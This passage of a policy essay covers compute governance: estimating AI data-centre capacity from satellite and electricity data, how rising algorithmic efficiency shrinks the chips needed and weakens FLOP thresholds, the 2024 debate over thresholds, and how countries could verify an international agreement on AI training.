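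Satellite images can also show whether a building is in use. Epoch AI concluded that one building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating, partly because the cooling fans had left coloured smears in the image, a sign that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. It uses about two and a half times as much power per unit of compute as Colossus 2, so a Chinese site built with Huawei's chips should be easier to spot than an American one with the same computing capacity.

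The estimates are rough, though. Epoch AI had just lowered the Horinger figures from 89,000 H100-equivalents and 184 megawatts when it published them (Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*). About 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, the range is 890 to 1,740 megawatts. Based on Sastry and colleagues' figure for a cluster of H100s, the 32,500 chips needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days would draw about 41 megawatts before cooling. The 850-megawatt uncertainty about Colossus 2 is about 20 times that. All of Colossus 2, working at the same efficiency, would finish such a run in about two days.

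A site with only 32,500 H100s would probably not be in the ranking, because Epoch AI generally includes sites that will reach roughly 100 megawatts when complete. Smaller sites are harder to find. In September its tracker covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). A government could do considerably better than a research group working from public sources, because it has better satellites and can demand records from electricity companies.

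Electricity records can reveal the steady load of a large training run, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that climate models and other scientific computing can look similar. Nobody has published how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, in tests where the operators cooperated. Even with cooperation, if one job in a hundred were training and the software were right 95 per cent of the time about both training and other jobs, only about one in six of its alerts would be correct.

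Sales records are better for finding owners whose sites nobody has photographed, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes gaps in them. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be in use for weeks or months. Epoch AI's ownership estimates leave out smuggled chips and don't cover where chips are located. They also put a significant minority of compute under "Other", because the available records don't show who bought it.

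### Selling to smaller and national clouds

The owners of the 29 per cent of compute outside the five big American companies include SpaceXAI, cloud specialists such as CoreWeave, Chinese companies and many smaller owners. If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, their share is about 5.8 million, or roughly 180 times what a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that this compute were spread evenly among 290 owners with 20,000 H100s each. Each owner would need nearly five months to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and an official would have to know what all 290 were doing. If three or four companies owned most of the compute, a few visits might be enough. Nvidia could have made every chip in either case, so a concentrated chip supply doesn't guarantee that there are only a few owners to monitor.

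National clouds, which governments own or sponsor to keep computing under their own control, may be large and easy to see from space, and the seller knows exactly what it delivered. But the operator answers to its own government, which can be the best source of information about how the chips are used or can refuse to share customer records and let inspectors in. The United States can make access a condition of an export licence, and it has the most leverage before the chips arrive. Barnett adds that governments may keep chips in sensitive military data centres, or stockpile them if they expect an international ban.

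### How quickly the same capability needs fewer chips

Some researchers think governing AI through compute is becoming less effective, however the chip market is organised. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, a trend known as algorithmic efficiency. Supporters of compute governance accept the basic point. Sastry and colleagues write that progress in hardware and software will "over time erode the effectiveness of many compute governance mechanisms".

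If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a model that takes *N* chips today will take

N ÷ gᵗ

chips after *t* years, for a run of the same length. The table starts from 32,500 H100s and looks three years ahead.

| Yearly efficiency gain | H100s needed after three years | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,500 | 41 MW |
| Twofold | 4,100 | 5 MW |
| Threefold | 1,200 | 1.5 MW |
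| Sixfold | 150 | 190 kW |
| Tenfold | 33 | 41 kW |

A satellite analyst can find a 41-megawatt site with some effort, but 190 kilowatts of computing would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. Faster chips reduce the power needed further. Legal thresholds also become less effective as algorithms improve, because they are set at a fixed number of operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in a little over two years. With a sixfold yearly gain, it would take about 15 months.

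So a lot depends on the rate, and published estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, based on research from 2024. Barnett cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared pairs of models with similar capability and found yearly reductions in compute from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, though the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. Such comparisons are easily distorted when the models were released close together. If a new model needed a fifth of the compute of one released a month earlier, a naive calculation would put the yearly gain at 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

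The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead. As a rough check, this implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 13-fold a year, which is closer to the *Rosetta Stone* median than to the safety report's range. The figure depends on the institute's assumptions.

The gains from new methods may also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested many of the past decade's improvements at small scale. It found that for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over ten years could have been as little as 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, which is less than the gain from better hardware. An earlier estimate was 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. The 20-fold figure can't be applied to a frontier run, which uses ten billion times more compute, but it does suggest that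 someone with a few chips benefits less from new methods than the headline rates imply.

Progress has also been uneven. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. An official who plans for compute requirements to fall threefold every year could instead see little change for several years and then a sudden large drop.

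### The 2024 argument over thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the compute thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many weights. She also objected that governments had not justified their choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and that no deployed model had yet reached 10²⁶, the American threshold. She preferred a threshold that adjusted automatically to each year's models, combined with a risk index based on several measures.

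In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. They saw thresholds as an initial filter for choosing which models officials should examine, with tests of the model itself determining what the developer must do. Regulators need a measure that is easy to calculate and available before training starts, when there are no test results yet. Heim and Koessler agreed that thresholds would need updating, but thought it was unclear whether to raise or lower them. Better efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold, but it should rise if models above it turn out to be harmless or if cheap computing brings in many small developers.

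The largest training runs have now probably passed the higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed it by the end of 2028 and that 165 will have passed 10²⁵. Lowering the thresholds as training becomes more efficient would cover even more models, which makes Heim and Koessler's dilemma harder than it was in 2024.

Hooker's doubts about training compute as a measure of capability look better founded now. When GPT-4 was current, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data, partly because later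 fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. That advice has become less sound as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning after the main run.

Outsiders also have a harder time checking any of this than they used to. There appear to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. Ansari notes that European and American rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that there has been no independent technical way to verify them. An efficiency gain at one company could move a model across a threshold without outsiders knowing.

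### Why the frontier may stay concentrated

The falling number of chips doesn't mean that everyone catches up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two results of the same trend. If a developer invests *i* dollars, hardware prices determine how many operations it can buy, *f_h(i)*, and its algorithms determine the performance it gets from them:

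p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, so a developer needs a smaller investment to reach a fixed level of performance. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a developer that keeps its investment the same also gets better performance each year, which they call the performance effect, and the company with the most compute benefits from this as much as any other.

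Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a smaller company with 10²⁴. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the smaller company can match the leader's present model in a little over four years. If it improves sixfold, that takes about two and a half years. By then the leader can use the same compute as before to train a model that would have taken 10²⁸ FLOP at the start. In practice, leaders also use more compute each year, and according to the safety report, compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold annually.

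On this reasoning, dangerous capabilities should appear first at the companies with the most compute, and officials who watch those companies would see them first. Pilz and colleagues claim only that oversight of the largest investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". They also say that smaller companies catch up if extra performance stops mattering beyond some level, as with reading handwritten digits, and that when a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train one.

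That second limit already matters a great deal. The best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, rather than the two and a half to four years in the example, partly because their developers have substantial compute of their own and can learn from stronger models' outputs. So the performance effect is a good reason to expect the frontier to stay with a few companies, but not to expect a long delay before others have similar models.

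Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* estimated that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's power per chip, that would take around 2.1 gigawatts. A run that big would be far easier to notice than today's, even as the hardware needed to train a model as capable as a current one shrank to a few racks.

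### Which aims need only the frontier to be visible

Whether the decay of thresholds matters therefore depends on what a government is trying to do.

| Aim | What officials need to see | What efficiency gains change |
|---|---|---|
| Get early warning of new dangerous capabilities | The few developers with the most compute | Little, while more compute still gives better models |
| Slow the leading developers | Their training, experiments and post-training | Slowing growth in compute achieves less |
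| Keep a lead over another country | Total compute on each side | Little, if both sides have the same methods |
| Stop anyone from training a model with a particular dangerous capability | Every cluster that could train it, and any released copies | The smallest cluster that matters keeps shrinking |

Early warning is the most durable of these aims. Hooker's moving threshold would suit it well, because a rule that covers the top few per cent of each year's models always includes the frontier. The threshold would be no use for the last aim, because a model at the frontier in 2026 would fall outside the rule within a few years while remaining just as dangerous.

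For that last aim, a threshold has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore argues that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly, and cites the European Commission's power to do so without full approval from the European Parliament. But each time the threshold falls, there are more clusters to inspect. Barnett says compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Well before that point, officials would have to choose between intrusive inspections of ordinary businesses and letting some training go unseen. By then, the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be more useful than a lower threshold.

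### Inference and training across several sites

Training thresholds also don't count inference, the computation used to run a finished model. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as one trained above it. Adding inference to the legal total wouldn't work well, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model.

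The same paper notes, however, that improvement levels off unless researchers find ways to use the extra computing, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much might waste most of it. Barnett adds that if dangerous results need a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and an agreement on training would already cover those clusters. Customer checks would still apply to anyone renting that much capacity. Even so, officials could no longer assume that a model's danger is fixed when its training ends.

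Training across several sites creates a similar difficulty, because the size of any one building becomes a poorer guide to the size of a run. Ansari also reports that software for recognising training is less accurate when the work is spread among providers. This changes little for frontier developers, since officials know who they are and can ask for a run's total compute. But if an agreement depends on finding unknown developers, Barnett expects that governments would have to monitor smaller clusters or limit their memory, which would be more intrusive.

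### How countries would verify an agreement

An international agreement would have to deal with all of this at once, even though the governments involved don't trust one another. Inspectors in the monitored data centres that Barnett proposes would have to confirm that the chips were running permitted work, mainly inference on existing models, without exposing too many commercial secrets.

Each government would also have to prove to its rivals that it had no large hidden stock of chips. Concentrated production makes this easier, because inspectors could compare what the factories made with what each country declared. That comparison would be less complete because of China's own production, past smuggling, and chips in military facilities that no government wants to open.

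Ansari reviewed 20 technical mechanisms that such an agreement might use, and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Billing records and coarse power monitoring are ready now, but they rely on a cooperative operator. A meter built into each chip would provide much better evidence. Current chips such as the H100 count their operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that a proper meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

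That is five and a half to eight years in total. If the number of chips needed falls threefold a year, a run that takes 32,500 chips today would take about 77 after five and a half years and about 5 after eight. Meters could still verify limits on frontier runs, but they would come too late to enforce a ban on models as capable as today's. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, instead of waiting for tamper-proof hardware. This seems sensible, because a broken seal would at least warn others that a government had tampered with the hardware.

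If countries don't trust the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that they are off. A shutdown is much easier to verify than a limit on training, because power meters and satellite images of cooling fans can help show that a large site is idle. But it would cut off everyone who uses the models, around a billion people in OpenAI's case.

The laboratory leaders and staff who called for pacing AI development in 2026 asked for less than this. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator can see experiments, post-training and internal use of models, which satellite images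 cannot show. Covering the five leading American developers would take a few dozen people rather than a worldwide inspectorate.

Evaluators can only report on the companies that admit them, though, so each laboratory would want to know that its competitors had accepted equally good evaluators. Coordinating the pace of development would also require an agreed way to measure it. Training compute alone is a poor measure after GPT-5. A limit on all research compute would be harder to evade, but someone would have to separate research from serving customers, which often runs on the same chips.

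Global cooperation would bring back the problem of mutual inspection, at least between the United States and China. The amount of inspection needed would depend on how long the agreement was meant to last. Barnett thinks that holding back progress for more than a few months would probably require restrictions on AI research too, including interviews with researchers to check what they were working on. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer can do the same work after six months with a little under 60 per cent of the compute, so a fixed threshold could still work during a short pause. After five years, the developer would need less than half of 1 per cent of the original compute.
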